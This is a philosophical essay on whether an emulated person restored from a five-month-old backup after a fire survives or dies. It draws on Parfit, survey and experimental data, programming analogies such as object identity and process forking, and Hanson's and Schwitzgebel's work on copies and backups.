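If survival is partly a matter of convention, the conventions people already have are relevant. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports the views of 1,785 professional philosophers in 2020. Of the 1,575 who answered the question about the teletransporter, 35.24% accepted or leaned towards survival and 40.06% towards death. Of the 1,016 who answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 27.46% chose survival and 54.23% death. Some of those who chose death may have doubted that an emulation would be conscious, which is not in dispute in Ada's case. PhilPapers warns against comparing these figures with those of 2009, because the two surveys used different populations and methods.

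About a quarter (25.52%) gave some other answer about the teletransporter. They might include philosophers who agree with Parfit that the question can be empty, although some who chose "survival" or "death" may also have only been saying which word they would use. The blog post *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) points out that those who thought the traveller survives were also more likely to think that people survive uploading.

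Weaver and Turri (2018), in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, tested whether ordinary people think a person can be in only one place at a time. In their first experiment, 100 US residents read a story online about Derek, who owns a "Quantum Teletransporter". In one version, he wants to visit his wife on Venus, and a figure steps out of the machine there and hugs her. In the other, he also wants to visit his mother on Mars, and a second figure steps out there and hugs her. Derek's house on Earth is empty afterwards.

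Of the people who read about two figures, 70% said that Derek hugged both his wife and his mother, but only 56% ticked both planets when asked where he was. Some people who said he hugged both women therefore did not place him on both planets. In the version with one figure, 2% ticked both planets. A second experiment, with 101 new participants, replaced the machine with surgeons who put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies, and 73% said that he hugged both women. People still gave such answers in further experiments where the two figures lived apart for a week or their bodies changed in different ways.

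*Is personal identity intransitive?* (2024), by the psychologists Julian De Freitas and Lance Rips, casts doubt on whether people really think of one person as two. In three experiments, participants imagined that someone had duplicated them. They were more likely to identify with the copy if the original had been killed, and those who had switched to the copy tended to switch back if the original was revived. In two further experiments, the copies were equally good and the original did not survive. Participants identified with both copies less often once they considered practical matters, such as whether both could share a bedroom with the original's spouse. They also reported that they could not imagine both points of view at once.

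These results suggest that many people would accept the woman of 8 August as Ada, because the operators started her only after the original was gone. But Derek's figures and the imagined duplicates have no five-month gap in their memories, so the experiments are a poor guide to how people would treat such a gap.

It is also not always clear what participants mean by "the same person". *One—But Not the Same* points out that such studies often find that moral considerations affect the answers. But an experimenter who describes a man before and after some change, and calls him "he" throughout, has already implied that there is only one man. A participant who says the man is no longer the same person may mean only that his character has changed.

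Weaver and Turri quote Parfit as saying that thought experiments can reveal what we believe about identity, which need not be the truth about it. A poll is weak evidence about who survives if that is a further fact, but if it is only a matter of convention, people's judgments are part of the convention. Still, judgments that change when someone mentions a bedroom do not look like a settled convention. They suggest that people have never needed a convention for talking about copies, just as the club's members never needed a rule about reviving it. Participants who read about Derek could not answer that the question was unsettled, because every description they could choose had either Derek or someone else doing the hugging.

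### The night before the fire

On 31 July, Ada knows that the fire is coming. Her friends assure her that the courts and her family will treat the woman of 8 August as her, and that any further question is only about words. Ada could answer that she wants to know whether she will ever feel anything again after the fire, not what people will call this woman. It seems that she either will or won't, and neither a custom nor a percentage seems to answer her question. A contributor to the online discussion *The imperfect transporter* makes the same objection, that a traveller's survival is not a matter of degree, although how much he differs afterwards may be.

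This is a serious problem for the social account. If the courts changed their minds on 7 August, the woman who woke the next day would still have the same sensations. Bamford and Danaher can explain why she will believe that she is Ada, but somebody else could believe that too, and Ada was asking whether she would be the woman who woke.

Parfit has a better reply, because he does not answer her question by appealing to custom. He can ask Ada to describe the two possibilities she has in mind. In both, her process stops on 1 August, and a week later a woman wakes who remembers Ada's childhood, feels her own toothaches and sincerely says that she has survived. Nobody remembers learning the cello in either case. Even the woman herself could not tell which possibility had come true. Ada seems to be picturing something inside her that will either reach 8 August or be lost in the fire. If no such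 thing ever existed, it did not keep her in existence from Monday to Tuesday either, and she cannot lose it in the fire.

This view is hard to believe, even for people who find no fault in it. Walker notes that Parfit admitted he still had some doubt that he would survive teletransportation. The doubt may only be a habit, formed in lives where body, memory and experience have always stayed together.

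Someone who believes in a further fact can also hold that it exists even if nobody could detect it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 24.18% of respondents accepted or leaned towards an *epistemic* view of vagueness. On the usual version of this view, an exact number of grains makes a heap, although we can never know which number. Perhaps there is likewise an exact number of cells at which Parfit's surgeons would kill him. But if heaps have an exact boundary, presumably our use of the word "heap" sets it, and Ada wanted an answer that did not depend on how anybody used a word. The boundary she needs would have to come from something else, and it is hard to say what that could be in a mind whose every value the operators can read and copy.

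## What the comparison with software classes and objects shows

Programmers can read and copy every value in a piece of data, but they still need to know whether two names refer to the same piece of data or to separate pieces with the same values. Most programming languages have one test for sameness of values and another for identity. People who argue online about uploading often borrow programming vocabulary and ask whether a person is a *class*, an *instance* of a class, or something else that a computer can hold.

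### Two people called Bea

A class is a description from which a program makes objects, called instances of the class. It sets out what data each object will have and what the object can do. In a programming lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the lecturer defines a class of animals and points out that no animal exists yet. The program has to create an animal before it can have an age. Princeton University gives its students a class called `Person`, and each instance of it has its own name and age.

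A program reaches an object through a *reference*, a value that leads to the object's place in memory. Two references can lead to the same object. *Classes in Python*, a tutorial, demonstrates this with a list that contains 1 and 2 and has two names. When the programmer uses the first name to add a 10, the 10 also appears under the second name, because both names refer to the same list.

The Python example below creates a person called Bea, saves her data, and loads the data into a second object. The first Bea then learns to knit.

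```python
import json

class Person:
    def __init__(self, name, skills):
        self.name = name
        self.skills = skills

    def __eq__(self, other):
        return (self.name == other.name
                and self.skills == other.skills)

first = Person("Bea", ["swimming"])
saved = json.dumps(vars(first))        # write her data out as text
second = Person(**json.loads(saved))   # load it into a new object

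first == second    # True:  equal
first is second    # False: not the same object

first.skills.append("knitting")

first == second    # False: no longer equal
first is second    # False: still not the same object
```

The lines under `__init__` give each new person a name and a list of skills. The lines under `__eq__` count two people as equal if they have the same name and the same skills. The saved data is a line of text containing Bea's name and her one skill.

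Just after loading, the two Beas are equal, but they are not the same object. Once the first has learned to knit, they are no longer equal. If the programmer had written `second = first` instead of saving and loading, there would have been one Bea with two names, and the tests for equality and identity would both have returned true before and after she learned to knit.

This seems to favour the view that restoration makes a new person. The woman of 8 August would be the second Bea. She matches the Ada of 1 March but not the Ada who played the cello, and she was never the same object as either. But neither test measures quite what Ada wants to know.

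In programming, the programmer decides what makes two objects equal. In BYU's lecture slides *Classes and Objects*, students compare two Java objects, each a `Person` named Jerod Wilkerson. By default, Java only checks whether they are the same object, which they are not, but the class can define its own rule for equality. If Bea's class had compared names and ignored skills, the two Beas would have stayed equal after the knitting. Anyone who thinks that Ada is a type has to make a similar choice about what the type may leave out.

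The test for being the same object involves no such choice, but it only compares objects that exist at the same time. On 8 August, nothing is left of the process that burned. If the program had deleted the first Bea before loading the second, the line `first is second` would have produced an error, not "False". Noting the first Bea's memory address before deleting her wouldn't help, because the system might load the second at the same address, and this would hardly show that the first had survived.

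The test can also give the result "same" where that is hard to believe. A program can replace every value inside an object, and existing references will still lead to that object. If Ada's operators overwrote her running process with her brother's state, it would be the same object by this test, although it would now have her brother's memories and none of hers. *The Identity of Types* discusses a milder case from *Star Trek*, in which a woman called Kira temporarily takes on the memories of another woman, Lela. It concludes that Kira is then the same type of person as Lela but a different token. That seems right for Kira, who still has her own body. Ada has no body apart from her machine, so being the same object could comfort her only if she thought that she *was* the machine, or some part of it.

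### Is the original the class?

In one online discussion of copied people, a participant considers an original, A, and a copy, B. The participant accepts that both are "instances of person X", but denies that they are two instances of a class in the sense taught in introductory computing courses. The participant says that A is the class and only B is an instance, so A and B are different people.

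Others reply that it doesn't matter which of the two came first, since they differ only in location at first. On this view, they soon have different experiences and become different people to each other, but both are still person X. The sceptic answers that it matters to you if you are the original and somebody then kills you, and asks whether a child one of them fathered would also be the other's. The sceptic thinks that even a fast wireless link that kept their memories in sync would only make them parts of one hybrid being, not the same person.

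When the others ask what the copy lacks, the sceptic suggests that no copy could match the original's quantum states exactly. One of them replies that the sceptic's own atoms and quantum states have changed since last year, yet the sceptic doesn't claim to have died. The sceptic eventually admits to being unable to say what is missing, but still expects to be dead after the copying. That admission is honest, but it means the comparison with classes adds little to the argument.

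Calling the original the class expresses the feeling that the original comes first and the copy depends on it, but a class does not normally hold any individual's memories, so it cannot be what the sceptic is afraid of losing. The `Person` class contains nothing about Bea or swimming. If the program deleted both Beas, the class would be unchanged and could still produce people with other names.

In the formulas for emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, the update rule f and the rule g, which turns states into behaviour, correspond to the instructions in a class. Ada's state x(t) corresponds to the data in one object. Since everything that learning changes is part of the state, operators could use the same rules to run Ada, her brother and anyone else whose brain they had recorded in the same detail. The class would then be something like "emulated human being", and each of these people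 would be an instance of it.

The stored state is therefore much more like the line of text in the example than like the class. Python's standard tool for saving objects makes the same division, storing an object's data and the name of its class but not the class's instructions, which the program that loads the object must already have. Similarly, the March state would be useless to operators who had lost the software that ran it.

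Someone could write a class just for Ada, with all her memories up to 1 March built in as starting values. The two women who wake on 8 August would then be two instances of the class Ada. This is probably what people mean when they say that an original and a copy are both instances of person X. But an instance is normally made from a class that already exists, whereas the operators would have had to write this class from a woman who was already alive. The idea also restates the type view, so it has the same trouble explaining how the cello could belong to Ada.

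Some programming languages suit the sceptic better. The language Self, for example, has no classes, and programmers make a new object by cloning an existing one, the *prototype*. A prototype has its own data, so it could hold somebody's memories. An original person who served as the pattern for a copy would be a prototype in this sense.

Even so, a prototype has no special standing. Its clone is an object of the same kind, and a programmer can clone the clone, so we can't decide which object to mourn by knowing which came first. The comparison fits Ada's case less well in JavaScript, which also uses prototypes, because a new object there can keep a link to its prototype and use the prototype's data wherever it has none of its own. If a programmer later added a knitting function to the prototype, the new object could use it too. The woman of 8 August has no such link to Ada, so nothing Ada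 learned after the save reached her.

### One process that forked

A second online dispute begins with someone who would regard uploading as death if it destroyed the body. "I am an instance of a class, not the class itself," this person writes. To avoid arguing about the word "I", the writer then restates the worry as one about "this instance", which expects to be dead and minds this, even if other instances remain.

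Another participant replies that one instance forks into two, and that claiming one of the two *was* the original instance brings back "I" under another name. Someone also proposes that the past self, the upload and the surviving body are three separate instances of the same class. The person who started the dispute sees only two, with the second "forking at the moment of upload" and running the same program under a new process number. The writer then doubts that the two sides will find common ground.

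In the Unix family of operating systems, a running process can fork, which means that the system creates a second process with a copy of everything in the first one's memory. Both then continue from the same instruction. The first keeps its identification number and the second gets a new one, so that other programs can tell them apart. If uploading is like forking, the man who walks out of the scanner is the one who walked in, and his upload has just begun to exist.

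Counting three instances makes sense if an instance is a momentary state, and counting two makes sense if it is something that lasts. Programmers count both ways. A list of running processes would show two, while an archive of saved states could contain three: one from before the fork and one from each process afterwards. So the participants could agree about everything that happened in the computer and still disagree about how many instances there were. By taking an instance to be one or the other, each had already decided whether a person lasts from one moment to the next. Another participant told the worried writer as much, suggesting that the universe doesn't contain the kind of lasting instances the writer wanted. Karnofsky, who thinks that a new person replaces him at every moment, would presumably agree.

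The process number also doesn't help us decide whether the woman of 8 August is Ada. Linux has a tool that saves a running process to disk and starts it again later, normally with its old number. If Ada's operators used something like it, the woman would have the number that Ada had. But an operating system reuses the numbers of processes that have ended, so an unrelated process could also have been given that number.

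Forking is still a better comparison than classes, because it distinguishes what came before a split from what came after. One participant imagines Melville writing the first half of *Moby-Dick* in one notebook and the second half in another, then writing a different second half, in which Ahab lives, in a third. The second and third notebooks both continue the first, but neither is the first. Ada's case is as if the second notebook burned and, a week later, somebody started a third from where the first stopped. Another participant objects that "Moby Dick" can name either one object or a set of them, and that treating a person like the set assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

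Some people in the discussion prefer the idea of dying during the scan to the idea of forking. One would rather have the technicians destroy the body as they scan it, so that the original has no experiences after "his last save point" and never has to think that he missed out on being uploaded. For this person, the worst outcome is to be on the branch that the record leaves out. Ada spent 153 days on such a branch, but she learned an instrument in that time, and it would be odd to tell her that stopping her on 1 March would have been kinder.

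### Identity by purpose

Programmers manage without a single answer to these questions because they can decide what counts as the same thing to suit the task. *Instances and Copies*, a programmer's essay from September 2000, begins with a single file, such as an add-on for a computer game. It argues that backing up the file gives you two copies of one thing rather than two things, and that the same is true if you email it to your friends or write out its binary digits by hand on paper.

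But suppose the add-on happens to be the right size for an encryption key, and you copy it to use as one. According to the essay, you now have two distinct objects, even though the digits and the copying operation are the same and only your intention is different. The essay admits that this example is contrived, but copying something for a new purpose is common. Copying last year's tax return as a starting point for this year's makes a new document, while copying it to a memory stick for safety does not.

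Under the rule, Ada's backup is clearly another copy of Ada, because her operators saved her state on 1 March for safety. If they had saved the same values on the same disk because they needed a second worker, the record would have been the beginning of someone else. Whether she would survive the fire on 31 July would therefore depend on why the operators had saved the record, which could not reassure her. The rule is a reasonable way to keep track of files, because files matter only for what people do with them. But Ada has purposes of her own, and she might reasonably ask why the operators' purposes should determine whether she survives.

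Counting people in code shows the same thing. Princeton's `Person` class keeps a total called `population`, which goes up by one each time the program makes a person in the usual way. If a program restored somebody this way, it would count them as a new person. Java also has a built-in way of loading saved objects, which normally skips the step that increases the total, so the total would not change. A programmer would choose between the two methods for convenience, and nobody would think the choice determined whether anyone survived.

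Ordinary language isn't much better suited to these cases. A contributor to the online discussion *When is a mind me?* remarks that English suits a world where it has always been safe to assume that "humans don't fork". Programmers have had to develop words for copies, versions and branches because their objects do fork. These words can describe what happened to Ada more exactly than "she" and "her" can, and would probably prevent some misunderstandings, but they don't settle which of the things described is the person.

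### File, program, process or machine

An emulated person would have to be something in or on a computer, but several things could qualify. Ordinary software has the same ambiguity: "my word processor" can mean the program that millions of people use or the window open on my screen. The table shows what each possibility would imply for Ada. A *virtual process* here is a process that we count as the same one so long as each state produces the next, whichever machine runs it.

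| If Ada is… | Pausing | Moving to another machine | Running in duplicate | Fire, then a start from the March state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the contents of a file | She continues | She continues | One person while the contents match | She continues, if the March version is still her |
| a program | She continues | She continues | One person | The fire cannot end her |
| a process on one machine | She continues, inactive | She ends | The second process is someone else | She ends |
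| a virtual process | She continues, inactive | She continues | She branches | The branch that reached July ends |
| a machine | She continues, inactive | She stays behind | The second machine is someone else | She ends |

The file is the most promising candidate for what the person is. A student who has worked on a thesis for a year will say it is the same thesis throughout, although the text has changed every week. If her laptop breaks and she goes back to a draft from March, she still has her thesis, without the last five months of work. But the student did the writing, not the thesis. A file likewise does nothing until somebody runs it, so it is a poor candidate for the person who practised the cello.

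If a program is just a set of instructions, Ada cannot be the program that runs her, since the same program might run her brother. Adding her memories to the instructions would distinguish her from him, but it would also turn the program back into something like the contents of a file. The philosopher Susan Schneider rejects both versions of the idea that a person is a program in an interview with The Humanist, *Mind & Self in the Transhumanist Age*. "We are not algorithms—we are a particular instantiation," she says, and having a brain that runs a program would not make her the program. She allows that an upload could have the same personality as the original, at least for a moment. She states her view clearly but does not argue for it, though Olson's doubts about whether a pattern could change give it some support.

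That leaves the particulars. If Ada is a machine, Olson's argument about matter applies, and she cannot move to a better machine. It is also hard to count people by counting machines. One large machine might run Ada and her brother at the same time, but that would not make them one person. Emulating one whole brain might also take hundreds of machines working together.

A process seems closer to a living person, since it does things and can stop. On a strict reading, a process belongs to one machine's operating system and cannot leave it, but this looks too strict because data centres often move running systems between machines. The first machine copies the system's memory to the second while the system keeps running, then pauses it briefly to send the latest changes, and the second machine takes over. Users connected to the system may notice nothing. If each move ended one person and began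 another, Ada could die during a conversation and neither she nor her friends would find out.

Pausing raises a similar difficulty. A laptop that hibernates has an empty memory overnight, as Ada's machine did when her operators switched it off, yet its owner will say that a document has been open all week. Owners who say this are treating the process as virtual. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?*, a forum post about chatbots, reports an example from Chalmers that supports them. An Amazon shopping cart exists on several machines in different parts of the world, yet the shopper has one cart, and it reliably keeps what she puts in it. Chalmers concludes that the cart is real, though virtual. Schneider has argued on the other side that ordinary physical objects follow a continuous path through space and time, and that a mind sent to a computer as data would not. The cart doesn't follow a continuous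 path either, but it is perhaps too unlike a person to show whether a person must follow one.

Philosophers have recently faced a similar choice about language models, the programs behind chatbots. One stored model serves many conversations, as one class serves many objects. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of the things involved, if any, would have a mind. The model itself is a poor candidate because it doesn't change during a conversation. The hardware is no better, because successive messages may go to New York, Texas and California, and one processor can handle several conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin think a *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in one conversation, is a stronger candidate. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers entities "bound to conversation-based memory threads", which can continue even if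 another model takes over halfway. Jonathan Birch denies that anyone lasts through the conversation. He compares it to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, each of whom has read the full notes. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than notes passes from step to step. In the model Llama 3 70B, for example, predicting what follows the 101st fragment of text draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier fragments. But anyone with the model and the transcript could recalculate what those links carry, so it isn't obvious that they add much to the notes.

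Running a virtual process in duplicate brings back the problem of branching. In the discussion about the original and the class, one participant imagines a thousand simulations of the same person in the same surroundings, having exactly the same experiences. This participant thinks switching one off would kill nobody, because a person is a set of mental states and those states still exist. Another objects that it would reduce the amount of that person in the world. A third asks how anyone would measure the amount. Would a simulation count twice if its transistors were twice as thick, or if it checked every result before going on? Treating the thousand simulations as one person would avoid these hard questions, but they can be one person only while they match. If one of them stumbles, she has an experience that the others lack, and switching her off a minute later would destroy something that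 exists nowhere else.

Ada was in that position from the first moment after the save. If she was a virtual process, her operators could have paused her for a week or moved her across the world without ending her. Restarting her from March is different, because her state when the fire reached her never led to another state on any machine. A shopper whose cart went back to last week's contents would still call it her cart, but would complain about the missing items because she remembers adding them. The woman who wakes on 8 August does not know that anything is missing until somebody tells her the date.

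## Memory loss after restoration: forgetting or death

Once somebody has told the restored woman the date, she may say that she has forgotten the past five months. People also say they have forgotten a night of heavy drinking, and nobody thinks that the person who drank has died. Ada's brother could instead say that one woman learned the cello, stopped speaking to him and died in a fire, and that the woman who now invites him to lunch did none of those things. Each description is supported by an argument that starts from a case that seems clear and changes it in small steps until it becomes Ada's.

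### Rollback and parallel running

Suppose there is no fire. On 1 August the operators overwrite Ada's process with her March state while her machine is running. Many people would say that Ada is still there but has lost five months of memories. Now suppose that the operators instead delete her process and, a moment later, start the March state on the machine beside it. The *rollback argument* compares the two:

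1. If the operators roll Ada back, she forgets five months of her life but survives.
2. If they delete her process and start the March state on another machine, they destroy the same memories and leave a mind in the same state.
3. Using a different machine cannot by itself turn forgetting into death.
4. So Ada also survives deletion followed by a restart.

The fire was an accident, and a week passed before the restart, but someone who accepts the argument is unlikely to think either fact matters.

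The *parallel-running argument* adapts the reasoning that Shriya's successor uses to disown what Shriya did after the save:

1. If the operators had started the March state on a second machine in March, the fire would still have killed somebody, even though the second woman was safe.
2. What happened differs only in that the operators started the March state in August.
3. The date on which they start one process cannot determine whether the end of another is a death.
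4. So the fire killed somebody.

David Lewis could accept both conclusions, since on his account two people shared Ada's life up to the save and only one of them died in the fire. But the Ada of 31 July would not survive either the fire or a rollback. Anyone who thinks there was just one person on the machine has to reject a premise.

On the type view, whether a rollback is forgetting or death depends on how much the type includes. If Ada is a type broad enough to cover both her March and July states, she would have lived on in the woman started in March, so the fire would have killed nobody even in the parallel-running case. This contradicts the first premise of the parallel-running argument. If the type includes the cello and the quarrel, nothing embodies it after a rollback, and the first premise of the rollback argument is false.

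People who think that restoration makes a new person because Ada was her machine will reject the third premise of the rollback argument, since on their view the choice of machine matters a great deal. If the operators roll back Ada's machine, it is still the same machine, but if they start the March state on the one next door, they leave Ada behind. The drawback of this view is that Ada would have to care intensely about which of two identical machines the operators used, although nobody could tell which from the resulting woman's behaviour. People who identify Ada with a process have a harder choice, because they must decide whether a process can survive having all its data replaced at once.

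If psychological continuity is what matters, and it can only run forward in time, then no chain of continuity leads from the Ada of 31 July to the woman on the machine after a rollback. Rolling her back is then as bad for her as deleting her. This view is consistent, but it is hard to believe that losing only the last ten minutes would be as bad as deletion.

Both arguments assume that each case must be either forgetting or death. People who think survival is a matter of degree or convention can reject that assumption. Those who emphasise social recognition can also argue that the starting date matters. A woman started in March would have had her own home and friends by August, and Ada's family would have mourned Ada, whereas a woman started after the fire takes Ada's place among family and friends.

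By August, a woman started in March would also have lived for five months, so she would no longer match the stored state. To remove this difference, suppose the operators had run her for one second in March and then paused her until 8 August. She would have woken in almost the same state as the woman they actually started. It is hard to see how that one second could determine whether the fire killed anybody, so the starting date does not seem to be the argument's weak point. But pausing the second woman all that time also makes it less obvious that the fire would have killed somebody, and this was supposed to be the clear case.

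### Parfit's sleeping pill

Parfit compared the Branch-Line Case with his own experience of taking sleeping pills. He stayed awake for an hour after taking them, but the next morning he remembered nothing of the second half-hour. He describes himself as having been on a psychological branch line during that half-hour, because when he woke, his mind continued from its state before the half-hour began rather than from its state during it.

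Suppose that Parfit solved a practical problem in that time and decided what to do. Normally, forming the intention would be enough, but the man who woke up would not have it. Parfit would have to write himself a letter, as if to somebody else, and leave it where he was sure to see it. He once found such a letter under his razor, though he could not remember writing one.

He points out that taking the pill is just like a version of the Branch-Line Case in which nobody makes the replica until the man on Earth has died. Ada's case is the same, except that her branch lasted 153 days rather than half an hour.

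Elsewhere in the book, Parfit discusses an imaginary community, invented by Thomas Nagel, in which everyone over thirty goes once a year into a machine that destroys them and makes a younger replica. He adds that people there also have a new record of themselves made every day in case of fatal accidents, and concludes that they are potentially immortal. Someone who died one evening and was restored from that morning's record would lose most of a day's memories. Parfit does not discuss this loss, but he apparently did not think it amounted to dying.

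Speaks (2018), in *Personal identity and division*, explains why comparing a replica's memory loss to the effect of a pill that erases half an hour of memory might be reassuring. Nobody is terrified of taking such a pill. Remembering the lost half-hour on waking would be only a little better, and we might feel the same about what a replica cannot remember.

Someone who thinks the brain is what matters can easily explain this lack of fear, since the same brain is in the bed the next morning. The pill also probably prevents lasting memories from forming rather than erasing established ones. By contrast, months of practice had already changed Ada, and she had plans that depended on them. She also had no reason to write letters to the woman who would wake in August unless she knew the fire was coming.

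Parfit thinks the length of a branch can matter. Suppose he is about to die but has a replica who was created forty years ago and has lived a separate life since. He thinks this would be better than ordinary death but "not nearly as good as ordinary survival". If the replica had been created only ten minutes ago, he thinks it would be about as good as ordinary survival. Five months falls between the two, and Ada's successor has spent none of that time becoming somebody else, so Ada's prospects look fairly good by Parfit's standards.

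They may still not feel good to her. Parfit says that the man on the branch line has to direct his concern for the future backwards to the point of division and then forwards along his replica's life. He admits that this is difficult and that it is one of the cases in which his view is hardest to believe. On 31 July, Ada would have to think back to before the quarrel and the first cello lesson to find anything to look forward to.

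### Copies that exist for one task

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society in which short branches are normal. An "em" is an emulated person, and most ems are temporary copies who finish a short task and then face deletion. An em might make a copy of herself to check some accounts while she does something else. When the copy finishes, the long-lived em carries on without any memory of the accounts.

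This is the parallel-running case on a small scale. If deleting the copy kills somebody, most people in this society die soon after they start work. If deletion is only forgetting, the copy is much like a party guest who is too drunk to remember the evening but can still enjoy it, and who does not regard going to sleep as the end of her life.

However, the guest was at the party, and she has the headache in the morning. The long-lived em never looked at the accounts, so to call the copy's deletion forgetting, we have to say that the em has forgotten something that happened to her while she was also somewhere else. Parfit thinks this is less strange than it sounds. He imagines dividing his mind for ten minutes in an exam to work on a problem in two ways at once. Each half would be unaware of what the other was thinking, but both would be his. The comparison helps if one already accepts that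 a single person could have two separate streams of consciousness. But Parfit's two streams reunite at the end of the exam, whereas the copy is deleted without being reunited with the em.

The copies might not mind having short lives. Hanson (1994) predicted in *If Uploads Come First* that cheap, fast copying could make natural selection a powerful influence on human values again, and that most uploads would come to value life even when it was hard or short. People willing to make copies for short tasks would presumably leave more copies than people who refused.

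That would explain why the copies were calm, but it wouldn't show that they were right to be. Parfit similarly argues that evolution would have given us our concern for the future whether or not it was justified, so the fact that we all have it is no reason to think it is justified. If everyone in Hanson's society called deletion "forgetting", that would be equally weak evidence that nobody was dying.

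### What human amnesia spares

Human amnesia rarely removes as much of a person's recent life as restoration does. Parfit notes that most people with amnesia lose their memories of particular experiences and of some facts about their own lives. They still know other facts, and they can still speak or swim.

Henry Molaison had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, when he was 27, and afterwards could form hardly any new memories of events. In a psychologist's test, he still improved over three days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he could not remember having tried it before. He lived until 2008. If forgetting a whole day meant that a person had died, Molaison would have died about 20,000 times in those years, but the people who looked after him dealt with the same man throughout.

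Other kinds of amnesia are brief. In transient global amnesia, someone suddenly stops retaining new information and may ask the same question every few minutes. The usual diagnostic criteria require the attack to end within 24 hours. The patient knows who she is throughout and later remembers little or nothing of the attack. Sedatives such as midazolam can have a similar effect. A patient may talk to the staff during a minor procedure and be unable to recall the conversation afterwards.

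If a human cellist forgot five months of lessons the way Molaison forgot his practice, she might still be able to play what she had learned. She might also feel uneasy around her brother without knowing why. The restored woman has no such traces, because the March state replaces her skills, moods and habits as well as her memories of events. Operators who wanted to imitate human amnesia would have to keep most of the July state and remove only the memories of events.

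This also weakens Williams's argument from the fear of pain, which is one of the best reasons for thinking that Ada would survive a rollback. *Psychological continuity, spectrum arguments, & the possibility of uploading*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, quotes Parfit's version, in which the victim is already in pain when a surgeon starts to change his memories and character, and has no reason to expect the pain to stop. But if Ada had not been in pain on 1 March, rolling her back would stop her pain at once, because the pain she feels in August is part of the state that the operators overwrite. No experience continues through a complete rollback, whereas at least one, the pain, continues throughout the surgery.

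In other ways the restored woman has lost less than many patients, including Scott Bolzan, whose amnesia cut him off from his whole past. Nobody concluded that Bolzan had died. We seem to call a loss amnesia rather than death because the same living body has been there all along, not because of how much memory was lost. Ada has no such body, so calling her loss "amnesia" assumes that something else kept her in existence through the fire, and the two arguments are about that assumption.

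### Backups five months, ten years and thirty years old

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel varies the age of the backup. When Shriya is restored from a five-month-old backup, her companion Alaleh tells her the main things she missed, and she has to retake a knitting course. Schwitzgebel thinks the loss of five months is significant enough to mourn, but he doubts that "dies" is the right word. He compares Shriya to Mario in the video game, who "dies" only in the sense that he loses progress and goes back to a save point.

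Mario's player, though, remembers the level and usually does better the next time. Shriya has no player to remember for her. Alaleh can warn her about parachutes, but to Shriya it will be like hearing about a stranger's accident.

Schwitzgebel then supposes that Shriya could not afford a backup for ten years, and so comes back at 25 instead of 35. In another variation, her last backup is from when she was five. The restored child would be nothing like the woman who jumped, and would probably grow up into somebody very different. Schwitzgebel says this would be much more like death, and suggests death would become a matter of degree.

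Losses can come in degrees even if death does not. Dying at 20 is usually worse than dying at 90, although the person is equally dead either way. So someone could say that Shriya dies in all three cases, but that her death is less bad when the backup is recent because more of what she cared about will continue. Or they could say that she survives in all three, with worse amnesia the older the backup is.

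Neither "forgetting" nor "death" is easy to apply to backups of every age. If Shriya always dies, even a one-second-old backup is no use to her. If a thirty-year-old backup means survival, then a woman who loses her career, marriage and opinions should be comforted that a five-year-old will wake up in her place. Schwitzgebel's suggestion avoids both results, although it leaves open the degree to which each case counts as death.

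A similar view appears in the online discussion about whether an original person is a "class". One participant asks whether a person would have died if somebody imprinted their memories from six months ago over their present ones. Another replies that they are content to call themselves the same person as six months ago, and so to say that the same person would continue, minus some potentially valuable experience. But they do not think there is a real fact about this. They say it would not be wrong to call them a different person from the one of six months ago, and to say that the replacement had destroyed somebody. If another person's memories were imprinted instead, they say, they would cease to exist.

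The reasoning in the first half of this answer has an implausible consequence. Most people are also content to say that they are the same person as the child they were at five. If that is enough, replacing a woman of 35 with her five-year-old self would not end her life. The participant can avoid this by relying on the second half of the answer, which treats "the same person" as a description that we may choose to use or not. That description is much more natural when the gap is six months than when it is thirty years, where it becomes strained.

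In the same discussion, this participant says that it matters much less whether someone lives or dies if all the information they contain also exists elsewhere. By that standard, the fire mattered a good deal, because the full memories of the cello lessons and the quarrel existed only in Ada. Even someone who accepts that she came back has to admit that something irreplaceable was lost.

If the fire destroyed somebody, her life began long before 1 March. Ada noticed nothing when her operators saved her state, and she went on with what she was doing. A word for a person who begins at a save and ends when the machine burns would be of little use. Parfit says the same of "day-persons", Nagel's term for beings who exist only as long as their consciousness is uninterrupted and so die whenever they fall asleep. There are as many day-persons awake now as there are conscious people, but their lives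 begin and end, by definition, at points where nothing important happens. The woman who learned the cello had also had Ada's childhood. If she died, her life had lasted many years, and the woman of 8 August remembers nearly all of them.

### What would a degree of death measure?

A reader commenting on Schwitzgebel's post says that backups force us to put a number on how much of a person has survived, and that we have never had such a number for ourselves. In an example from the Notre Dame slides, a wealthy benefactor adds one cent to a poor professor's bank account every second. After ten years the professor has about $3.1 million and is rich, although no single cent made him so. "Rich" is vague, but everyone knows that it depends on how much money a person has, whereas it is not clear what we should count when part of a life is lost.

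The length of the lost interval is the simplest measure, but it is ambiguous for emulated people. Most of the ems in Hanson's book run much faster than humans. If Ada's machine ran her at ten times human speed, she would have experienced more than four years in the 153 days between the save and the fire. The time she experienced seems a better guide to her loss than calendar time, although her brother would have missed only five months of her company.

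Parfit argues that psychological continuity is not enough, because direct psychological connections matter too. He imagines knowing that in two days, the only experiences he remembers will be tomorrow's. The chain of memories from one day to the next would be unbroken, but most of us would deeply regret losing every memory of our past life. He says the same about ceasing to love people and abandoning one's aims.

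He also denies that keeping half of the usual connections is half as good as surviving. In his view, the value of my relation to a future person depends both on how closely we are connected and on what I think of that person's features. If hypnosis removed his laziness, his untidiness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life, he would be much less connected to the man who woke up, but he might welcome the change. How much of a person survives is therefore a separate question from how well things have gone for her, and a single number for "degree of death" could not measure both.

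Suppose that two other emulated people, Ines and Tom, also lose their machines. Ines is restored from a backup that is six years old. She spent those years on routine shifts, watching the instruments at a remote observatory. She made no new friends, and her opinions and ambitions hardly changed. Tom's backup is only three weeks old, but in those weeks he met the woman he wanted to marry, lost his religious faith and made peace with his father. Ines has lost about a hundred times as much time as Tom, but he has lost more in terms of relationships and values.

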